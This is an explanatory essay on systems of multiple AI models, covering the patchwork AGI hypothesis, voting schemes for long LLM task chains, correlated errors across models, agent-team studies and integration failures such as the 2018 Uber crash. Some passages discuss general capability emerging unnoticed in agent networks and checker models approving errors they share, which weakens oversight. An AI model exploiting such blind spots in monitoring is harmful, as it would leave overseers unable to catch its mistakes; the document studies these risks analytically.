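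None of this shows that narrow systems could not have got there. A measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter helps to show why. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it as a guide to what "general" means. The measure is a weighted average of an agent's performance across all tasks that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

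Here V(π, μ) is the expected score of agent π on task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. The sum depends only on what the agent does, so a network with one input and one output would get the same score as a single model that behaved identically.

The same theory gives some reason to expect generalists to outperform specialised systems across a wide range of tasks. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure, may lose to a specialised algorithm on a particular benchmark. But if both have the same training data, AIXI is certain to overtake the specialised algorithm eventually as the set of tasks widens. No computer can run AIXI, so this result describes a theoretical limit and doesn't establish which product a company should buy.

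Specialized systems remain useful where they are far ahead of general models. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but cannot do much else. A general model that calls AlphaFold can answer questions that neither could answer alone. Useful combinations of AI systems seem more likely to look like this than like a network in which every part is narrow.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

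Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave Drexler's argument a new form in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper published in December 2025 and later revised. They proposed that general capability may first appear in a group of agents none of which has it alone, which they call patchwork AGI. Drexler mostly imagined developers combining services, while Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a network that becomes general without anyone intending it, and perhaps without anyone noticing at first.

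Tomašev and colleagues give the example of producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and agent A then combines the results into a summary. They describe financial analysis as something the group can do but no single member can.

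That is true of the four agents as described, but they differ mainly in the tools they can use. B has a search tool and D can run code. One current general model with both tools could probably write the report by itself. If all four agents used the same base model, the result about single-model workflows described earlier would apply, and one conversation with the same tools could reproduce the team's work. Agent A also has to know what a financial report contains before it can divide up the task, so it plays the role that the designer played for the adder.

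The example would be more convincing if C could do something that A's model could not learn to do from instructions. Tomašev and colleagues give several sources of such differences, including specialised training data and limits on how much text a model can take in at once. Another is scaffolding, the software around a model that determines its steps and tools. Scaffolding for legal work may make a model better at law and worse at everything else, so two agents can have different strengths even if they share a model.

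The rest of Tomašev and colleagues' case is economic. They expect businesses' preference for cheaper models to create demand for many specialised agents, and for routers and orchestrators to direct work among them. Even if the best models become much cheaper, they argue, specialists may still cost slightly less. The network stays sparse if agents remain difficult to connect, but if common standards such as MCP and A2A make connecting them almost effortless, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

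Falling prices make it less clear that specialist models will spread. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose a call to a general model costs 10 cents and a call to a specialist costs 1 cent. A firm that makes a million calls a year saves $90,000 by using the specialist. If both prices fall fourfold annually, after two years it saves only about $5,600 a year, which may not cover the cost of building and maintaining the specialist. The saving could stay large if newer models need much more computing power, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues also raise. But a firm that wants something cheaper than the best model often buys a smaller general model. Price differences are therefore better evidence that firms will use a variety of models than that those models will be narrow.

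Tomašev and colleagues also argue from the weaknesses of individual models, but one of those weaknesses has since shrunk. They write that most models have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which measures time horizons, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the figures cover mainly software. Still, a group of models can add less if its best member can already do two days' work alone.

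How suddenly patchwork AGI could appear depends mostly on the orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think skills might accumulate gradually, or a better orchestrator might arrive and make much better use of existing agents. The second seems possible, since rewiring the same five gates can turn a useless circuit into an adder. They also suggest that a network might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could find one another through directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack. Each agent would then do a little of the designer's work by recognising what it cannot do and choosing which other agent to ask, which also takes some understanding of the task.

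People could fill the remaining gaps. If agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow expert jobs or physical errands, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". They accept that including people can make the idea trivial, since a group with a capable person in it already has general intelligence. They care about how much the people do and decide.

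Recognising patchwork AGI would be difficult because there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also look for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information and act as "intelligence cores". On the first test, a group of fifty agents may beat its best member simply because it has fifty times the computing power and a search tool the member lacks. A fairer test would give the best member the same tools and as much computing power as the whole group, and count only the tasks it still cannot do.

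### Groups of agents that are already general

*From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, comes from another Google DeepMind team, although Matija Franklin worked on both papers. It uses much of the same reasoning about division of labour, but the members of its groups are already AGIs, defined as systems that roughly match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a large group of these AGIs could become an artificial superintelligence (ASI). By their definition, an ASI should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

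A network of general agents avoids the main difficulty with narrow components, which is their dependence on one capable orchestrator. Each general agent can work out how to split an unfamiliar task and can take over another agent's part. Developers can also copy an AI agent along with everything it has learned, which they cannot do with human staff. One coordinating agent could in principle talk to every other agent directly, where a human organisation would need layers of managers.

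Genewein and colleagues also describe how specialisation could lead to more specialisation. A group that divides its work well frees resources, which it can spend on more members and on specialities that were not worth having before. They compare this to human history, where Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

But they write that specialisation in today's AI groups is "often superficial", because it usually consists of giving a general model different instructions. This is awkward for the patchwork hypothesis, which needs agents with different abilities. Most of the efficiency gains come from working in parallel. Ten copies of one model can read ten annual reports in the time one copy takes to read one, which may get an analyst the answer before the market opens, but working in parallel does not enable them to understand a report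 that none of them could understand alone. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a group built from a single model can become more intelligent than its members.

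## How errors add up and cancel in chains of AI components

A group of AI systems can be more or less reliable than its members, even if it is no more intelligent. The simplest case is a chain in which one wrong step makes the result wrong. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent (an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another), the whole chain is right with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*.

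The freezer claim had four steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, about 96 per cent of claims would go through correctly. At the same rate, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. A chain of a million steps would have an even chance of success only if each step failed less than once in 1.4 million tries.

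Real chains can be more accurate than this. A misread invoice number does no harm if no later component uses it, and a fraud model may flag a total that the parser got wrong. Errors can also overlap. If all four systems go wrong only on the same 1 per cent of claims, because the photographs are blurred, the chain gets 99 per cent right instead of 96. Overlapping errors therefore make a chain more accurate, but they undermine the usual remedy of repeating each step several times and taking a vote.

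### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Computers of the early 1950s contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. John von Neumann worked out how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. He presented this work in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which were published in 1956.

His basic idea was to feed the same input to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each machine errs independently with probability *η*, the majority is wrong when exactly two machines err or all three do, which has the probability

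3*η*²(1 − *η*) + *η*³ = 3*η*² − 2*η*³

If each run of a step has an independent error probability of *η* = 0.01, a majority vote among three runs is wrong with probability of about 0.0003. Voting at each of 100 steps raises the chain's success rate from 37 to 97 per cent. Running the whole chain three times and voting only at the end would not help, because at least two of the three runs would be right only 30 per cent of the time.

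Von Neumann also allowed for faults in the part that counts the votes. If it reverses the result with probability *ε*, the output is wrong with probability

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If *ε* is 1/6 or more, repeated voting cannot control the errors. The error rate drifts towards one half over many steps, until the output no longer depends on the input. If *ε* is 8 per cent, the error rate settles at around 10 per cent. A short program that counts identical answers almost never gets the vote wrong, but a language model that reads several answers and picks the best one can.

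Von Neumann's designs needed enormous numbers of parts. One tripled the number of parts for every extra step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would have needed more parts than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe. Another replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that carried the same signal and, after each operation, used majority votes within the bundle to correct wires carrying the wrong signal. He calculated that if parts failed 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 5,000 in a few per million. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time, but he noted that reliability rose quickly with bundle size. Bundles 25 per cent larger would have made the machine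 about 1,600 times as reliable.

### A million moves without an error

Repeating a call to a language model is much cheaper than building 14,000 copies of a circuit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to a very long chain of calls to a large language model (LLM). They chose the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so their 20 disks took 1,048,575.

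Each move was a separate task for GPT-4.1 mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI used here in a very narrow role. The prompt gave it the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and both went into the prompt for the next move.

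For every move, the system kept asking until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. The formula for this rule is easiest to derive if each vote is either the right answer, with probability *p*, or one particular wrong answer. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Its mirror image, in which every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote right, ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead and is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely. Every series has such a mirror image, so this is also the ratio between the wrong answer's chance of winning and the right answer's. Since one of them must win eventually, the right answer wins with probability

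1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

This is the reliability of one step, and the chain formula then gives the reliability of the whole task. The results for 1,048,575 steps with *p* = 0.99 are as follows.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Wrong decisions expected in the whole task | Chance of no errors at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
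| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A step needs about 3.1 votes on average when the required lead, *k*, is 3, and about 4.1 when *k* is 4. The system can therefore go from probable failure to near-certain success by making a third more calls. The required lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The worst case is when all wrong votes go to the same answer, because wrong votes spread over several answers are less likely to win.

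GPT-4.1 mini did better than 99 per cent, making an error roughly once in a thousand moves when its answers were of ordinary length. At that rate, the formula gives about a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle with a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues used that lead (*k* = 3), and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), because such answers often come from confused reasoning.

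The method depends on small steps. If the model had to produce 1,000 moves in one answer, with 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the system would rarely have two right answers to count. The computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of moves in each answer.

A few lines of ordinary code can solve this puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge, and they supplied the strategy. They were testing whether a model can follow a known procedure for a very long time, and left finding the procedure to later work. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, models also proposed ways to break the problem into parts, and other models voted on the proposals. This system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time, and pairs of six-digit numbers about 95 per cent of the time.

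Votes are also unusually easy to count in this puzzle, because any two right answers are identical. Two good summaries of the same insurance claim are almost never identical, so the insurer would need another model to judge whether they agree. That model could also make mistakes, like the vote-counters von Neumann analysed.

### When every vote is wrong

The voting formula assumes that the model is equally likely to err at every step. A model might instead always be right on 99.9 per cent of steps and always give the same wrong answer on the other 0.1 per cent. A chain of 1,000 steps would then contain none of the bad steps with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so it would fail about 63 per cent of the time. Requiring a larger lead *k* wouldn't change this, because every vote on a bad step would be for the same wrong answer.

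A model that errs at random on one step in 1,000 has the same average accuracy, but with *k* = 3 it would fail the 1,000-step task only about once in a million attempts. An ordinary accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to how much voting will help.

Asking a model the same questions twice can distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. That was encouraging, but the sample was too small to rule out repeated errors. By the statistical rule of three, finding no cases in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean around 300 repeated errors in the full puzzle.

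The full run contained repeated errors. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong on many more when the researchers kept very long answers and tried to repair bad formatting, and on fewer when they discarded such answers. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. The right answer still won, and its lead grew when the researchers collected extra votes afterwards. If slightly more of the answers had contained this misreading, a longer vote would have made failure more likely.

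Von Neumann knew that his results depended on errors being independent. He called a constant probability of failure "an unrealistic assumption" and warned that without randomness, errors might grow instead of cancelling, so his design shuffled the wires between votes. For language models, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

### Mistakes that different models share

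Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Correlated error is the tendency of different components to be wrong on the same inputs, often in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

Two public collections of model answers show how often models choose the same wrong option. In Helm, which Stanford runs, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. The other collection, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The average pair there agreed 42 per cent of the time,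 compared with about 13 per cent by chance, and every pair agreed more often than chance.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, or the official answer is mistaken, models can agree without sharing a particular weakness. Whatever the cause, a shared wrong answer can still win a vote. But the measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so a designer would also need to know how often that happens.

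Buying from a second company protects less against shared errors than one might hope. In the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and other features. In Helm, the difference was only 2.2 points. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. In Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

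Models that share errors are also worse at checking each other. When one model graded another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. In the freezer claim, an auditing model might approve a misread policy because it misreads the policy in the same way. Many companies build on the same few models, so the same mistake can recur in the insurer's, assessor's and auditor's systems, even if the three firms have never dealt with one another.

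Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring, where applicants rely on different employers making different mistakes. Each simulated firm ranked real résumés with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20 per cent. Not all of these rejections were necessarily errors, because the firms had the same job description and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to get a fair reading elsewhere than the number of employers suggests.

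### Teams of agents on longer tasks

Most work that companies give to agents is more varied than a million identical moves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of longer task. The revised version covers 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement of agents, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

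The teams were organised in four ways. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, agents debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The next table gives the single agents' average success rate on each task and the relative change when independent or centralised teams did the work.

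| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9 per cent) and office tasks (+6 per cent). Every arrangement improved financial analysis and made planning worse. The software and command-line results are the least certain, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks and the typical margin of error was 20 percentage points either way.

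The agents' records help explain the two extremes. A financial question splits naturally into parts, so one agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess its operations. In the planning tasks, each action depended on the last. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up budget the agents needed for the task.

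Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. That fits the software and planning results, but decentralised teams improved the office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The estimated effect is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how results from the same benchmark are related. It seems safer to ask whether a task splits into separate parts than to rely on a fixed threshold.

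The study reports an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised, where a single agent counts as 1. These factors estimate how much extra work comes from failures of coordination, based on the text that the agents produced. The paper puts the teams' failure rate at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. It could not be 17 times as high, because single agents already failed about half of the tasks. The amplification factor also had no significant effect on success by itself once the researchers took the other measures of coordination into account.

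The ranking of the arrangements is more believable than the size of the gaps between them. Where agents or an orchestrator checked the work, factual errors fell by 23 per cent on average, and by 31 per cent in financial analysis. Errors rose by about 5 per cent in independent teams, but these teams did not vote, so their results are not evidence against the method used to solve the Towers of Hanoi. Discussion also introduced errors, such as agents misreading one another's messages, which affected 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

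Checking removed less than a quarter of the factual errors, whereas voting removed every error from the Hanoi puzzle. Voting suits the puzzle because each move has one right answer, the model usually finds it, and its mistakes on different attempts are mostly unrelated. An orchestrator reviewing a financial analysis has no identical answers to count, and it may share the agents' mistakes if it runs on the same model.

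Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed different models. The centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while the decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. The researchers attribute this gain largely to the stronger model in each team. All 13 teams worked on web research, where agents often cannot verify what they find, so mixing models might still help on tasks whose answers are easier to check.

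## How sound components make a faulty chain

A chain of AI systems can fail even if every component passes its own tests. Developers test a component against its specification, which describes what it should do with its inputs but rarely covers how the next component will treat its output. Suppose a parser correctly extracts a total of $110 from a receipt, including $10 of sales tax. If the payment agent treats totals as excluding tax, it adds another 10 per cent and pays $121. Running the parser three times and taking a vote would not prevent this, because $110 is the correct total.

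### Assumptions that do not match

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

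The software handled each object in three steps. First, it combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to classify the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Next, it predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Finally, if the predicted path crossed the car's, the software changed the car's course or speed.

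Whenever an object's class changed, the prediction step ignored the object's earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so the software usually treated a newly reclassified object as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
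| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The woman was walking across the lanes, which the software never predicted. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software began a one-second delay called "action suppression". Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, unless the operator took over first. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television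 show.

When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent a collision altogether. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

An accurate prediction would have left enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited its braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so it could have started braking as late as 2.3 seconds before impact. (This rough calculation ignores any delay in processing.)

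The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but its parts had flaws. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Still, the changing labels would have done much less harm if the prediction step had kept her earlier positions, as Uber's later software does. The labels were changing guesses about the same object, but the prediction step discarded her earlier positions, which would make sense if a new label meant a new object. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

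Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also equipped it with an automatic braking system that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

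The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact, and it criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

Components can also fail together when each follows a sensible rule. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on US driving rules and another on Indian rules. In a simulation, an ambulance approached two cars from behind on a two-lane road. The US rules required cars to move right, and the Indian rules required them to move left. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Testing either copy against its own rules would not have revealed the conflict. The researchers caution that their simulation leaves out the sensors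 and continuous steering of real cars.

### Improvements that make the result worse

Improving a component can create a mismatch. Suppose a valuation model's estimates of the cost of spoiled food, made from photographs, are always $20 too low. A payment model that learned from these estimates and from past settlements adds $20, so its payments are right. The insurer then considers two valuation models that are more accurate. Model A is always $5 too low, while model B is either $10 too high or $10 too low, at random.

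| Valuation model | Its average error | Average payment error before retraining | Average payment error after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| A | $5 | $15 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $10 |

Both replacements make the payments worse at first, because the payment model keeps adding $20. Retraining solves the problem for model A, because the payment model learns to add $5 instead. Retraining cannot remove model B's errors, because the payment model has no information about which estimates are too high. Model B is twice as accurate as the original, but the original's error was easier to correct because it was constant.

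Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call a case like model B a "self-defeating improvement". Let *v* be an upstream model, *w* a downstream model that uses its output, and ℓ a model's error on a fixed test. Replacing *v* with *v′* is self-defeating if

ℓ(*v′*) ≤ ℓ(*v*) but ℓ(*w′*) > ℓ(*w*)

where *w′* is the downstream model after retraining on the new output. Model A does not meet this definition, although it could still cost the insurer a lot of money before anyone retrained the payment model.

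Model B is self-defeating because its output contains less of the information that the payment model needs. An improvement can also be self-defeating when the output contains all the necessary information, because the downstream model may be too simple to use it in that form or may have too few training examples to learn how.

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. An upstream model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby points shift more, and a point's depth is *C*/*d*, where *d* is its disparity and *C* depends on the cameras. Downstream models detect cars and pedestrians in the resulting three-dimensional picture.

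If *C* is 400, for example, a disparity of 40 pixels means a depth of 10 metres and a disparity of 8 pixels means 50 metres. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel adds about 26 centimetres to the estimated depth of the nearby point and about 7 metres to that of the distant one. The model with the smallest average error in disparity may therefore not be the best one for distant objects.

The researchers trained their original disparity model to minimise errors in depth, and its replacement to minimise errors in disparity. The replacement reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21 but was less accurate for distant points, and most of the cars were fairly far away. After retraining, one car detector's average precision (a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cars and false alarms) fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and a second detector's fell from 33.64 to 32.78.

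Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate, yet one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The other detector's 3D score hardly changed, but its score for detections viewed from above fell. The researchers suspected that noisier images of distant pedestrians had made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model improved both.

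A small gain on the upstream model's own test does not guarantee any gain downstream, but these results do not mean that better upstream models are usually harmful. With perfect disparities, the first car detector would have scored 68, far above its result with either upstream model.

Groups of models that vote have a related problem, which is that improving one model can make the group less accurate. Suppose three models are each wrong on a different 10 per cent of claims, so the majority is always right. The insurer replaces one of them with a model that is wrong on only 5 per cent of claims, all of which one of the other two also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong on 5 per cent of claims. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warned of this problem.

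### Users that nobody knows about

The insurer in the payment example at least knows that the payment model uses the valuations. Sculley and colleagues also described "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. These can arise when a model's predictions are stored in a log that other teams can read. A marketing team might find the insurer's fraud scores in such a log and use them to decide which customers get a renewal discount. If the fraud team then retrains its model to give storm claims higher scores, honest customers in a flooded town may lose their discounts, while the fraud team sees only that its model catches more fraud.

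Such dependencies are hard to find. Compilers and similar tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found that equivalent tools for data were far less common. They also warned about models that learn small corrections to other models. A fraud team might adapt its household model to car claims by adding a correction, then correct the result again for motorcycle claims. Improving the household model could then make the other two less accurate, so the team might leave all three alone. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock".

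In 2015, most components in such systems had narrow capabilities. General models used in narrow roles have the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of companies may build on one provider's model without telling the provider what they use it for. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, so it recommends testing every agent again after a software update. However, the marketing team in the example would not know about the update.

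Testing changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and revises itself while in use. One version adopted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. The balance between false alarms and missed fakes then reversed, and the system recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not restore the earlier balance.

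### Meaning lost in repeated rewriting

Information can also be lost over a series of handovers, even if no single handover loses much. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions and answers about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a new instance of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 graded the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent initially to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

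If every rewrite preserved the same share of the remaining correct answers, that share would be about 94 per cent, since 0.96 × 0.94<sup>8</sup> is about 0.59. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might reasonably approve every rewrite.

A question could count against the final text whether a rewrite had changed the relevant detail or left it out, so the result does not mean that 40 per cent of the text was false. A humorous version for teenagers can omit the name of a town and still be what the prompt asked for. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably preserve more, but an instruction to simplify or shorten a text can still lead any model to leave things out.

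The freezer claim includes a step like this, because the language model reduces the owner's account to five lines. If the owner mentioned that a neighbour had saved half the food, the summary could leave this out and still be a fair account of the storm. The payment agent would then pay for food that had not spoiled.

### Failures in current teams of agents

More recent evidence comes from teams of language-model agents. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular frameworks for building such teams on more than 200 tasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, they found that teams often did little better than single agents. They also read records of the agents' work and identified 14 kinds of failure. Their annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (This measure corrects for agreement by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement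 half the time, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94 per cent of the time.)

An early version of the study attributed about 42 per cent of failures to specification and system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 per cent came from problems between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information one agent did not pass on. The remaining 21 per cent or so involved checking the result or ending the task. These are shares of failures, so they do not show how often teams fail.

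The failures in the 37 per cent most resemble the mismatches in the Uber crash. Some of the design failures also fit the pattern of sound components in a faulty whole, because an agent with an unclear role can follow its instructions exactly and still leave a necessary job undone. But the figures do not rule out faults in the models, since a more capable model might have flagged the gap. Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple changes to the prompts or communication rules were not enough to fix these failures.

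Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects that included medicine, finance and coding. The agents failed more often by leaving an error uncorrected or handling the group's decision badly than by making isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Agents sometimes agreed too early or suppressed a correct answer from a minority. Because the researchers selected only discussions that failed, their results do not show whether discussion corrects more answers than it spoils.

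Safety assessments of individual models have the same limitation, because someone could misuse a combination of models in ways that separate tests of each would not reveal.

### What learning adds to ordinary faults

An engineer might call these ordinary integration faults, which can appear whenever people join separately built parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI. Conventional software can also fail badly. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code.

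The engineer is largely right about the Uber crash. Engineers could identify and change the design rules that made the software discard an object's earlier positions and wait a second before braking, and Uber did change how its software handled both situations. Undeclared users are also an old problem, and Sculley and colleagues note that software engineers already called it "visibility debt".

Learned components make such faults harder to prevent, partly because they lack a complete specification. Developers use machine learning when they cannot write the behaviour they want as rules. They can write a rule for calculating sales tax, but not one that recognises every pedestrian, so they rely on examples and a test score. The team building the next component can learn little from a good score about cases the test left out, or about which errors its own system can tolerate.

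A learned component can also come to depend on another component's mistakes without anyone intending it. In the valuation example, no engineer programmed the payment model to add $20, and the correction may not be a separate rule that someone could find and delete. Retraining can change many behaviours at once. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because altering one input can change how a model uses all the others.

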